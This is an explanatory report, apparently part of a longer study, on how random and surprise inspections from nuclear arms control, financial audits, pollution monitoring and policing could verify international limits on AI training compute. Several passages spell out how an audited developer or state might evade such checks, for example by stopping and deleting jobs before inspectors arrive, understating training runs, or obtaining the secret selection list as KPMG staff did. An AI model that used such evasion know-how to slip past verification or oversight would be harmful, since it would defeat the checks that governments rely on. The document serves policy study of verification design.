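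Short-notice random inspections are meant to cover every domestic transfer of nuclear material. Inspectors don't visit for each transfer, but the operator can't tell which ones they will miss. The inspections also make it harder for two plants to "borrow" material, passing it back and forth so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can prevent borrowing by inspecting both plants at once, but at fuel plants it may use short-notice random inspections instead. A company could try the same trick with AI servers, but it would be equally hard if the company didn't know which site inspectors would visit next.

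Enrichment plants pose a different problem because how their centrifuges are built and connected is secret. For plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less, the IAEA has an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, look at the equipment, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. Among other things, they check whether the plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. How often they may enter and what they may do there depend on the plant's design. Limiting visits protects the technology, and unpredictable dates let a few visits deter cheating.

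### New START's eighteen inspections

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), both sides had to maintain an extensive database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their weapons, and inspectors confirmed the data during their visits.

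Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two, at sites with only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One inspection combined two kinds of check that START I had counted separately.

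According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors on a Type One inspection under New START gave short notice, picked one missile at the base and counted its warheads. The host had already declared its forces, so it couldn't change the declaration to match the missile they picked. The inspectors could pick at random or because a satellite image had made them suspicious, and the host couldn't tell which.

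Inspecting ten randomly chosen missiles a year can reveal widespread cheating. If a country had 300 missiles and put extra warheads on 30 of them, ten random picks would have about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30. If it had overloaded only three, the chance would be about 10 per cent, but three missiles would hardly change the military balance. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told a Senate committee that the inspections would help deter cheating because each side would know that the other could uncover discrepancies (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

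The quota had the weakness that von Stengel analysed, because the host could count the visits. In the treaty's first year, each country used all 18 of its inspections, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so each then knew it would not be inspected again until the next treaty year. By October of the second year, the United States had only one Type One inspection left, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The host could do little with such a pause, though, because it would have had to load extra warheads and remove them before the new quota began, all under observation by the other side's satellites.

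Inspections under New START ended before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) says that Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022, citing sanctions and travel restrictions that kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates the end of inspections to 2023, when Russia also stopped the required exchange of data. Two days after the treaty expired, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two held talks.

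At the end of those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") described two countries with no arms control between them and cited a source who said there was no dialogue on the subject. In November, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), written for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such a statement does not restore inspections.

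No method of choosing which sites to inspect would have helped once Russia had closed them. An AI treaty would have the same weakness. The verifier would still hold the prover's old commitments but would need the prover's cooperation to open the records behind them.

### One instrument to use, another to take apart

Inspectors also need equipment that neither side has rigged. The host may suspect a hidden recorder in equipment the inspectors bring, while the inspectors may suspect that equipment from the host will pass anything. Random selection, a version of cut-and-choose, can reassure whichever side did not supply the equipment.

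*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the inspectors supply n identical instruments. The host takes n − 2 of them apart, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. The inspectors can't know in advance which two will remain. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at 2/[n(n − 1)], or 2.2 per cent for ten instruments.

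That figure is the chance that two rigged instruments both escape, so it applies only to a trick that needs both. A single rigged instrument among ten would have a 20 per cent chance of escaping. If one hidden recorder is enough to steal a secret, the inspectors would have to supply 40 instruments to reduce the host's risk to 5 per cent.

Taking a device apart also helps only if the examiner can recognise a hidden change. Kowitt and colleagues say that current techniques cannot rule out secret circuits in a modern digital chip, which has millions of components about 50 nanometres wide. They built an instrument from about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, that an examiner can X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of these parts carry the raw signal. The network taps proposed for AI data centres have to hash enormous amounts of traffic and would almost certainly need digital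 chips, so taking some of them apart would give less assurance.

### A warhead test that reveals almost nothing

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for an inspector to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning how it is built. The method is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof and depends on a random choice by the inspector. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) explains the protocol and reports an experiment.

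The inspector needs one reference warhead that she trusts, for example because she picked it herself from a missile on active duty. The host declares that other objects are identical to it. To compare them, the two sides send a beam of neutrons through each object and record how many reach the detectors behind it. These counts alone would reveal the warhead's design, so the host first preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block. If a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way and 500 behind a genuine warhead, the host preloads it with 700. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector then ends up at about 1,200, and the inspector sees only a uniform result that she could have predicted. A fake that blocks more or fewer neutrons produces a visible pattern.

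But a host with a fake could preload the detectors with the fake's complement, and the result would look uniform too. To prevent this, the host has to prepare one set of detectors for each object, including the reference, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes with which object. If nine of ten objects are fakes, the host can prepare nine sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. It then avoids detection only if the inspector places the matching set behind the reference, a 1 in 10 chance.

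The host may also escape detection because the measurement misses a mismatch. If the measurement does so with probability β, the host's greatest chance of escape with n objects is 1/n + β(1 − 1/n). For ten objects and β = 0.1, that chance is 19 per cent. The inspector can reduce it by repeating the test with newly prepared detectors. If the rounds are independent, the chance falls to 3.6 per cent after two rounds and 0.7 per cent after three.

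Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because the inspector could learn something about the objects from the pattern a mismatch leaves. An honest host that preloads its detectors carelessly runs a similar risk.

Random selection also protects the inspector from rigged detectors. The host makes the detectors, but the inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the rest home to check their calibration. Each detector is a glass tube filled with a gel, in which tiny droplets turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and it contains no electronics that either side could tamper with.

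Philippe and colleagues tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel. The genuine arrangement passed. Arrangements with the two sides swapped, a steel block added or a steel block removed all failed too clearly for chance to explain. Replacing a single steel block with aluminium was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a result that far from uniform 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector who tolerated a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have rejected this fake, but one who tolerated only 1 per cent would have accepted it. The experiment used no nuclear material and viewed the objects from only one angle.

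Later experiments have hidden the design in other ways. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) uses a filter whose thickness the inspectors don't know. The filter sits in the beam with the warhead's core, so the inspectors can measure only the combined effect of the two. Kowitt and colleagues added their simple circuit, which shows the inspectors only two neutron counts, one at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one at energies where it doesn't.

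They used highly enriched uranium to represent a genuine warhead part and depleted uranium to represent a fake. The ratio of the two totals was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a billion trials. This result comes from the two days when their neutron source was stable. They have not yet tried the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. An earlier paper proposed detecting that kind of fake by measuring the object at several random angles.

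No inspector has used any of these methods on a warhead under a treaty. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments can use technical methods to estimate how likely an inspection is to find a violation, but not to decide what likelihood is high enough. An essay on AI and arms control published by War on the Rocks in 2026 illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on procedures and wording, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty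 they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

The essay argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. If a year brought 100 unexplained tremors and five of them were secret tests, three random inspections would have had a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had a 31 per cent chance. Whether seven inspections would have deterred secret tests depends, as in the inspection game, on how much a government valued the tests. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same difficulty in choosing the number of re-runs.

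They would also face resistance to every increase. The essay's main claim is that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves uncertainty that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better technology doesn't necessarily break this cycle. Software that helps a verifier spot a forbidden training run could also help it infer from a series of harmless-looking reports how often a laboratory starts new experiments, or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips. The inspected state has to consider future software too, because its rival can keep the data and analyse it later.

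Random sampling limits the exposure but does not remove the conflict. In the running example, going from 300 checks to 600 would raise the chance of detection from 95 to 99.8 per cent but double the number of records the prover has to open. Each additional check adds less assurance than the one before for the same extra exposure.

The essay proposes reducing the conflict by letting the inspected party verify what a monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's design attempts this by giving the prover a copy of everything the network tap sends. The essay considers it an open question whether any such arrangement would hold up against a state.

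It also warns that some rivals may have no reason to agree. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to accept inspectors.

### What carries over to computing

Nuclear inspections work partly because the things they inspect change slowly. The IAEA's glossary gives a way to calculate the chance that a surprise inspection coincides with evidence of a violation, based on how often inspectors come and how long the evidence lasts. Suppose inspectors visit a site at random moments, six times a year on average. If a violation leaves evidence for 60 days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that time is 63 per cent. If the evidence disappears after an hour, as it might with a short computing job that nobody recorded,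 the chance is less than 0.1 per cent.

Even a short warning would ruin an inspection of a data center. IAEA inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see other places there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. A nuclear operator could hardly empty a storage hall in that time, but a data center operator could stop a computing job and delete its files within seconds.

Nuclear inspectors can also check for missing material by measuring what remains, because an operator that takes 2 kilograms of plutonium from a container leaves it 2 kilograms short. A developer can copy a model's weights without changing the original. The amount of plutonium that a bomb requires is also fairly stable, so the IAEA can look for the same missing amount each year. Developers, however, keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so an agreement that limits computing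 would have to lower its threshold from time to time. The number of checks would rise as the smallest training run worth hiding became smaller.

Computing has one large advantage over arms control, which is that a verifier can sample committed records far more often than inspectors can travel to missile bases. New START allowed each side to count the warheads on ten missiles a year, whereas a verifier with a closed auditing environment in the data centre could re-run 300 segments every day. The commitment also solves the problem of disappearing evidence, because once the prover has entered an hour-long job in its ledger, the verifier can still select it for checking months later.

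Arms control researchers are now trying to gain the same advantage for warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead, a chain of commitments to its location and status. Each time a warhead moves, the owner adds a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the treaty allows the move. The other side can later challenge the owner to reveal selected entries. The system combines an American and a Russian hash function and remains secure if either one does, so neither country has to trust the other's standard. The idea of exchanging sealed declarations goes back at least to a 2005 report by the US National Academies. A team that included Perry and Zhukov showed the State Department a prototype in 2023.

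The passport, like a committed ledger of computing, shows that the owner hasn't changed its records, but it doesn't show that they are true. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep their internal warhead databases accurate, since errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons. A company faces no comparable danger if it misreports a computing job.

Arms control inspection methods suit a data centre's hardware better than the work that hardware does. Inspectors can count and seal chips, cables and network taps, and find them again on the next visit. A prover would need time to add a hidden cable or swap a rack, and would leave physical traces, so surprise visits have a reasonable chance of catching it. The visits can also support the sampling of records by helping to confirm that no traffic bypasses the taps.

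## Surprise and random selection in financial audits and public inspections

Arms control inspections are too rare for anyone to measure how much a surprise visit changes behaviour. Accountants, environmental agencies and police forces carry out checks far more often, and some of their records show how people behave when they can predict a check.

### Drawing dollars from the accounts

Financial auditors can't examine every transaction either. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets a standard for sampling called *AS 2315*. It defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 per cent of the items in an account to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. *AS 2315* notes that auditors often know which accounts are more likely to contain errors and plan accordingly. Sampling helps most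 with the other accounts, where auditors have little information to guide them.

In monetary-unit sampling, a common method, the auditor draws individual dollars instead of invoices. Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it $1 million on 2,000 invoices, and the auditor wants to make 100 draws. The auditor picks a random number between 1 and 10,000, say 3,700, and goes down the list to the invoice that contains the 3,700th dollar. The next draws are the 13,700th dollar, the 23,700th and so on. The auditor then checks each of these invoices, for example by asking the customer to confirm the debt. Every dollar has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, so an invoice for $2,000 has a 20 per cent chance and an invoice for $10,000 or more is certain to be selected.

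The auditor will therefore find a single invented invoice for $30,000. A draw of 100 whole invoices out of 2,000 would include it only 5 per cent of the time. If the company instead scatters 30 invented invoices of $1,000 through the list, each has a 10 per cent chance of selection, and the auditor has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. That is close to the 95 per cent that the detection formula gives for 100 independent draws when 3 per cent of the dollars are false.

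The method also produces an estimate of the total error. If an invoice recorded at $1,000 turns out to be worth $600, the auditor assumes that the whole $10,000 interval it was drawn from is overstated by the same 40 per cent, or $4,000. Similarly, if a prover declared 1,000 chip-hours for a job that needs only 600 when re-run, a verifier could estimate how many chip-hours are overstated across the whole ledger.

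Monetary-unit sampling is much worse at finding amounts that are too low, because an understated invoice contains fewer dollars to draw and a missing one contains none. How much this matters in a compute audit depends on what the prover is trying to hide. A prover that conceals a forbidden job has to overstate permitted ones to make the ledger add up, which makes those entries more likely to be sampled. But a developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold would understate the size of its training run, making it less likely to be sampled. Financial auditors look for understatements by starting from a different list. To find unrecorded debts, for instance, they trace payments made after the end of the year back to the accounts. Compute auditors could similarly start from network records or a list of chips.

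### Rules that demand surprise

A company's staff can learn over the years what its auditors look at. If the auditors only test invoices above $5,000, a dishonest manager can write false ones for $4,900. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* therefore requires auditors to include "elements of unpredictability in the selection of audit procedures". The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, has long had a similar requirement. An auditor might test a few small invoices they would normally skip, or turn up at a warehouse without notice to count the stock.

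Such a rule leaves the amount of surprise to the auditor's judgement. It doesn't require random numbers, and an auditor who changes one or two procedures a year could claim to have followed it. Nobody can calculate a detection probability just from knowing that an auditor followed the rule. A law on AI audits that refers to general auditing standards, as the Illinois Act does, may therefore require some unpredictability but not necessarily a random draw.

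The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a more specific rule for investment advisers who have custody of their clients' money or securities. Unless an exception applies, the adviser must hire an independent accountant for a surprise examination every year. The accountant chooses the date, gives no notice and must not come at about the same time each year, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Surprise! SEC Approves Amendments to the Custody Rule* (2010). According to the SEC (2009), one of the accountant's main tasks is to confirm the clients' holdings with the custodian, usually a bank or broker.

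The SEC's *Advisers with Custody* (2017) explains that the accountant must verify all of the clients' funds and securities and report any material discrepancy to the SEC. Because the accountant checks everything rather than a random sample, only the date is uncertain. The date matters because the accountant sees what is in the accounts on that day. An adviser who had spent $1 million of a client's money could borrow that sum for a week if he knew when the accountant was coming. Two nuclear plants could use the same trick by passing material back and forth between inspections.

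In practice, surprise examinations can become predictable. Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules* reports that SEC staff found examinations that had taken place at the same time each year. The rule also shares a weakness with New START's inspection quota. It requires only one examination per calendar year, so an adviser examined in March can be fairly sure that there will not be another before January.

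### How KPMG got the list of inspections

The PCAOB checks audit firms, the audited party in this case, by choosing some of their audits and reviewing the working papers, where the auditors recorded what they tested and found. It reveals its choices only shortly before an inspection, to keep firms from doing extra work on the selected audits or changing their papers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *5 Former KPMG Executives And PCAOB Employees Charged In Manhattan Federal Court* (2018).

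Staff at KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, obtained these confidential lists every year from 2015 to 2017. KPMG later admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019).

KPMG was under pressure to improve. The PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits examined, or 46 per cent, up from 34 per cent the year before. In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on its inspections. He brought a list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the topics inspectors would focus on, and the PCAOB's criteria for selecting audits. Within days, his new superiors asked him for the list.

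It was of limited use in 2015 because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits. Nobody appears to have changed any of the papers. But Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which let them prepare better answers to the inspectors' questions. He also shared the selection criteria with a consultant KPMG had hired to predict the next year's inspections.

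In March 2016, Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. This time the papers could still be changed, because KPMG had issued its audit reports but professional standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Over the next few weeks, senior staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the purpose, a partner told the teams that this was routine work covering 35 banking clients. Prosecutors alleged that in some cases the senior staff did audit work that the original team had left out.

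The PCAOB had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' loan-loss allowances, the sums that banks set aside for loans they don't expect to recover. In 2016 it made no comments on the general allowance, and it singled out two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed as good examples. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them. If six in ten such audits are deficient, the chance that seven in a row have no such deficiencies is less than 0.2 per cent. The two groups of banks may have differed, and inspectors may have looked harder once they knew about the leak, but these differences would have to be large to explain the gap.

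In February 2017, Wada passed on a list of 47 clients, which he called "the grocery list" in a text message quoted by the prosecutors. Those audits were still in progress, so KPMG could have improved the audits themselves as well as the papers. But one partner who received a warning suspected where it came from, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation. The inspection results hadn't exposed the scheme. One participant had worried that the improvement was so large that KPMG couldn't explain a relapse if it failed to get the next list.

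KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for its illicit use of PCAOB data and for cheating by its auditors in the firm's own training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Auditors who had passed sent their answers to colleagues. Some also found that the link to the exam contained the pass mark, and lowered it until they could pass with less than a quarter of the answers right. Giving each candidate different questions would have prevented the answer sharing but not the lowering of the pass mark, which changed how the answers were graded.

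### What the leak shows about random draws

The PCAOB selected most audits for inspection by its own assessment of risk, but a random list read out over the phone would have been just as useful to KPMG. Random selection prevents a party from predicting which audits will be chosen, but it doesn't help once the list has leaked.

KPMG knew the PCAOB's inspection list in both 2015 and 2016, but it could rewrite its papers only in 2016 because the 2015 papers were already locked. The firm has since begun to lock its electronic papers within two business days of issuing a report, which leaves much less time to exploit a leak. A cryptographic commitment would be stronger than a lock that the audited firm controls. If the PCAOB had chosen which audits to inspect by dice or beacon after such a commitment, Wada would have had no list to pass on.

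Random selection would have hindered KPMG's consultant, who was trying to use the PCAOB's criteria to predict which audits it would inspect. The PCAOB had already been adding some random selections to its risk-based ones, partly because this might limit firms' ability to predict inspections, board member Jeanette Franzel said in a speech reported by CFO. According to Whitehouse (2015), James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, asked whether random selection could also show how common faulty audits are. KPMG's rate of 46 per cent doesn't measure this for the firm's audits as a whole, because inspectors had looked for risky ones. Similarly, an AI verifier that re-runs only suspicious segments couldn't use its results to measure how common faults are across all segments.

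The criminal case depended on whether a list of inspections is property. In 2019, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. In a *Motion Information Statement* filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in July 2023, prosecutors conceded that the evidence had not shown the list to be property under the wire fraud law, because its value lay only in the use of regulatory power. That December, the court granted their request to send the case back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. By March 2024, courts had also thrown out the convictions of the four defendants who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). One of them had already served her eight-month sentence.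 A law on AI audits that relies on a secret draw should therefore make leaking the draw a separate offence.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The KPMG case concerns one firm, whereas Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, measured the response to a predictable monitoring schedule across much of the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits for fine particles in the air and uses monitoring stations to judge whether each county complies. Many stations run only every sixth day because staff have to collect the filters by hand and send them to a laboratory. The EPA publishes each year's dates in advance.

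A station records nothing on the days when it is off, so Zou used satellite readings of particles in the air around 1,193 such stations from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was on average 1.6 per cent higher on the five unmonitored days than on the monitored one, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Neither the weather nor ordinary business follows a six-day cycle, so it is hard to see what other than the monitoring schedule could have caused the pattern.

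Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. There was none around stations that measured every day, or around more than 800 stations that measured other pollutants every sixth day but weren't subject to any limit. Zou also examined 490 cases in which the EPA's network lost a station. The gap in those areas disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. It seems that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days, not simply moving it to the rest of the week.

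The gap was larger than average when a county had more at stake. It grew to more than 7 per cent if the county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no gap if the air had recently been good. A county that breaks the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads.

Factories don't usually know last month's readings, so Zou suspected that local governments were involved. Many local governments issue warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can explain at most a small part of the gap.

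The EPA had considered random dates but decided that they would be too much trouble to administer, so the study has no stations with a random schedule and can't show how much one would have helped. At stations that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and could have been chance. Zou warns that such a schedule can still be gamed in some places. Daily measurement removes the problem, but it costs about $41,000 per station a year instead of $21,000.

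Choosing dates at random would help only if the local agencies did not control the monitoring stations. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. They report that one station in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution warnings. In an interview with Resources Radio, Zou described how the Acid Rain Program, which covers power plants, discourages skipped measurements. If too many readings are missing, the regulator fills the gaps with the highest values from the preceding days, so a plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor. Cankaya's rule that a missing record fails the challenge outright has the same purpose.

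### Fixed and rotating police checkpoints

Zou had to infer the effect of predictability from an existing schedule, but Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) were able to assign predictability at random in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. They worked with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan on a campaign against drunk driving, which covered the areas of 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Drivers had previously faced little risk of being stopped. In the comparison areas, surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of 925 nights.

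Each station's chief named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best of the three, on the same day of the week where possible. Others moved their checkpoints between the three places on random days, following the researchers' rota. Stations in both groups held between one and three checkpoints a week.

Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent. Fixed ones had no significant effect, although the police had put them where they expected to catch the most offenders. Over the weeks, officers caught fewer and fewer drunk drivers at the fixed checkpoints but a steady number at the rotating ones. Since accidents did not fall much around the fixed checkpoints, many of the drivers no longer caught there had presumably found another road rather than given up drinking.

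Nobody had announced the locations, but Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers learned them very quickly from experience. A developer that is audited regularly would be in a similar position, because each audit shows it what the verifier chose. If the choice follows a hidden rule, the developer may eventually discover it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, though, because rotating checkpoints covered three roads and fixed ones only one. Part of the benefit may have come from drivers meeting the police in more places. The best policy also depended on what drivers believed. In the researchers' simulations, a 100-day campaign was best for drivers who at first didn't expect checks on the lesser roads. If drivers had correctly understood the police's strategy from the start, a 20-day campaign with 90 per cent of the checks on the main road would have been better. This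 is another case in which theory favours concentrated checks, but it relies on drivers staying cautious for a while after a show of force, and a prover that knows the exact rules of an audit has no such reason for caution.

Consistent with the other two studies, Makofske's work on restaurant hygiene shows that inspectors find fewer violations when a restaurant can anticipate their visit. Staff can clean a kitchen in an hour or two, so a good result after a warning is weak evidence of how they prepare food on other days.

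### Studies that changed the chance of an audit

Two well-known studies of corruption that often come up in discussions of surprise audits test whether more auditing reduces cheating, not whether surprise does.

A 2007 paper by Olken reported an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4 per cent of such projects, but Olken arranged for some villages to be told before construction began that they would certainly be audited. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing. Telling villages that an audit was certain reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points.

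This audit worked even though the villages knew it was coming. That fits the earlier argument about committed records. A village can't swap the gravel under a finished road when the auditors arrive, so announcing the visit doesn't help it hide anything. However, a good deal of money still went missing in these villages, which suggests that the villagers doubted whether the auditors would find everything or punish what they found.

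Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) studied Brazil, where the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal funds. Because the choice was random, the researchers could compare municipalities that had been audited before with similar ones that hadn't. The previously audited municipalities had 8 per cent less corruption, and legal action against their officials was 20 per cent more likely. The researchers attribute the decline in corruption mostly to politicians' greater fear of legal consequences, and less to fear of losing votes.

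The lottery made the comparison fair and kept the government from targeting its opponents, much as dice do in an election audit. Every municipality in the study was subject to the lottery, so the results show how an audit affects the people who experience it, but not whether a lottery deters more than a published timetable would.

### What carries over to AI computing

None of these studies involved AI developers or governments with a secret military programme, but they show that people react to predictable checks even when they have fairly little to gain. Drivers in Rajasthan risked only a fine of about $50 and a day or so without their vehicles, yet many learned where the police were stationed.

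The size of the response is harder to apply to data centres. Zou found the largest gaps in counties whose industries could easily change their output from day to day, such as wood products, where plants often run below capacity. Data centres are even more flexible, because an operator can stop one job and start another within minutes. A prover that knew when a verifier would look at its chips could therefore probably hide much more than 1.6 per cent of its activity. This is a guess based on the mechanism, since nobody has measured it.

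A modest average effect is also less useful in an AI agreement than in road policing. Police have done well if rotating checkpoints prevent a quarter of night-time deaths, but if random audits deter four of an agreement's five members, the fifth can still carry out the training run that the agreement was meant to prevent. The field studies report averages over hundreds of towns or police districts, so they provide very little evidence about how the most determined party behaves.

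That party would also have better means of learning in advance what will be selected. KPMG did so through just a job offer and a disgruntled inspector. Few people understand large training runs, and the companies they would audit are among their most attractive employers, so similar moves between auditor and audited party seem likely. A state could also use its intelligence services to learn the selection.

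Random checks also need penalties to deter cheating. American counties risked losing road money, Indian drivers lost their vehicles, and Brazilian mayors feared the courts. An audit of AI computing can choose its segments perfectly at random and still deter nobody if the agreement attaches no comparable loss to a failed check. In an agreement between states, no court can impound a data centre, so the other members would have to impose the loss themselves, and the prover would judge beforehand how likely they were to do it.
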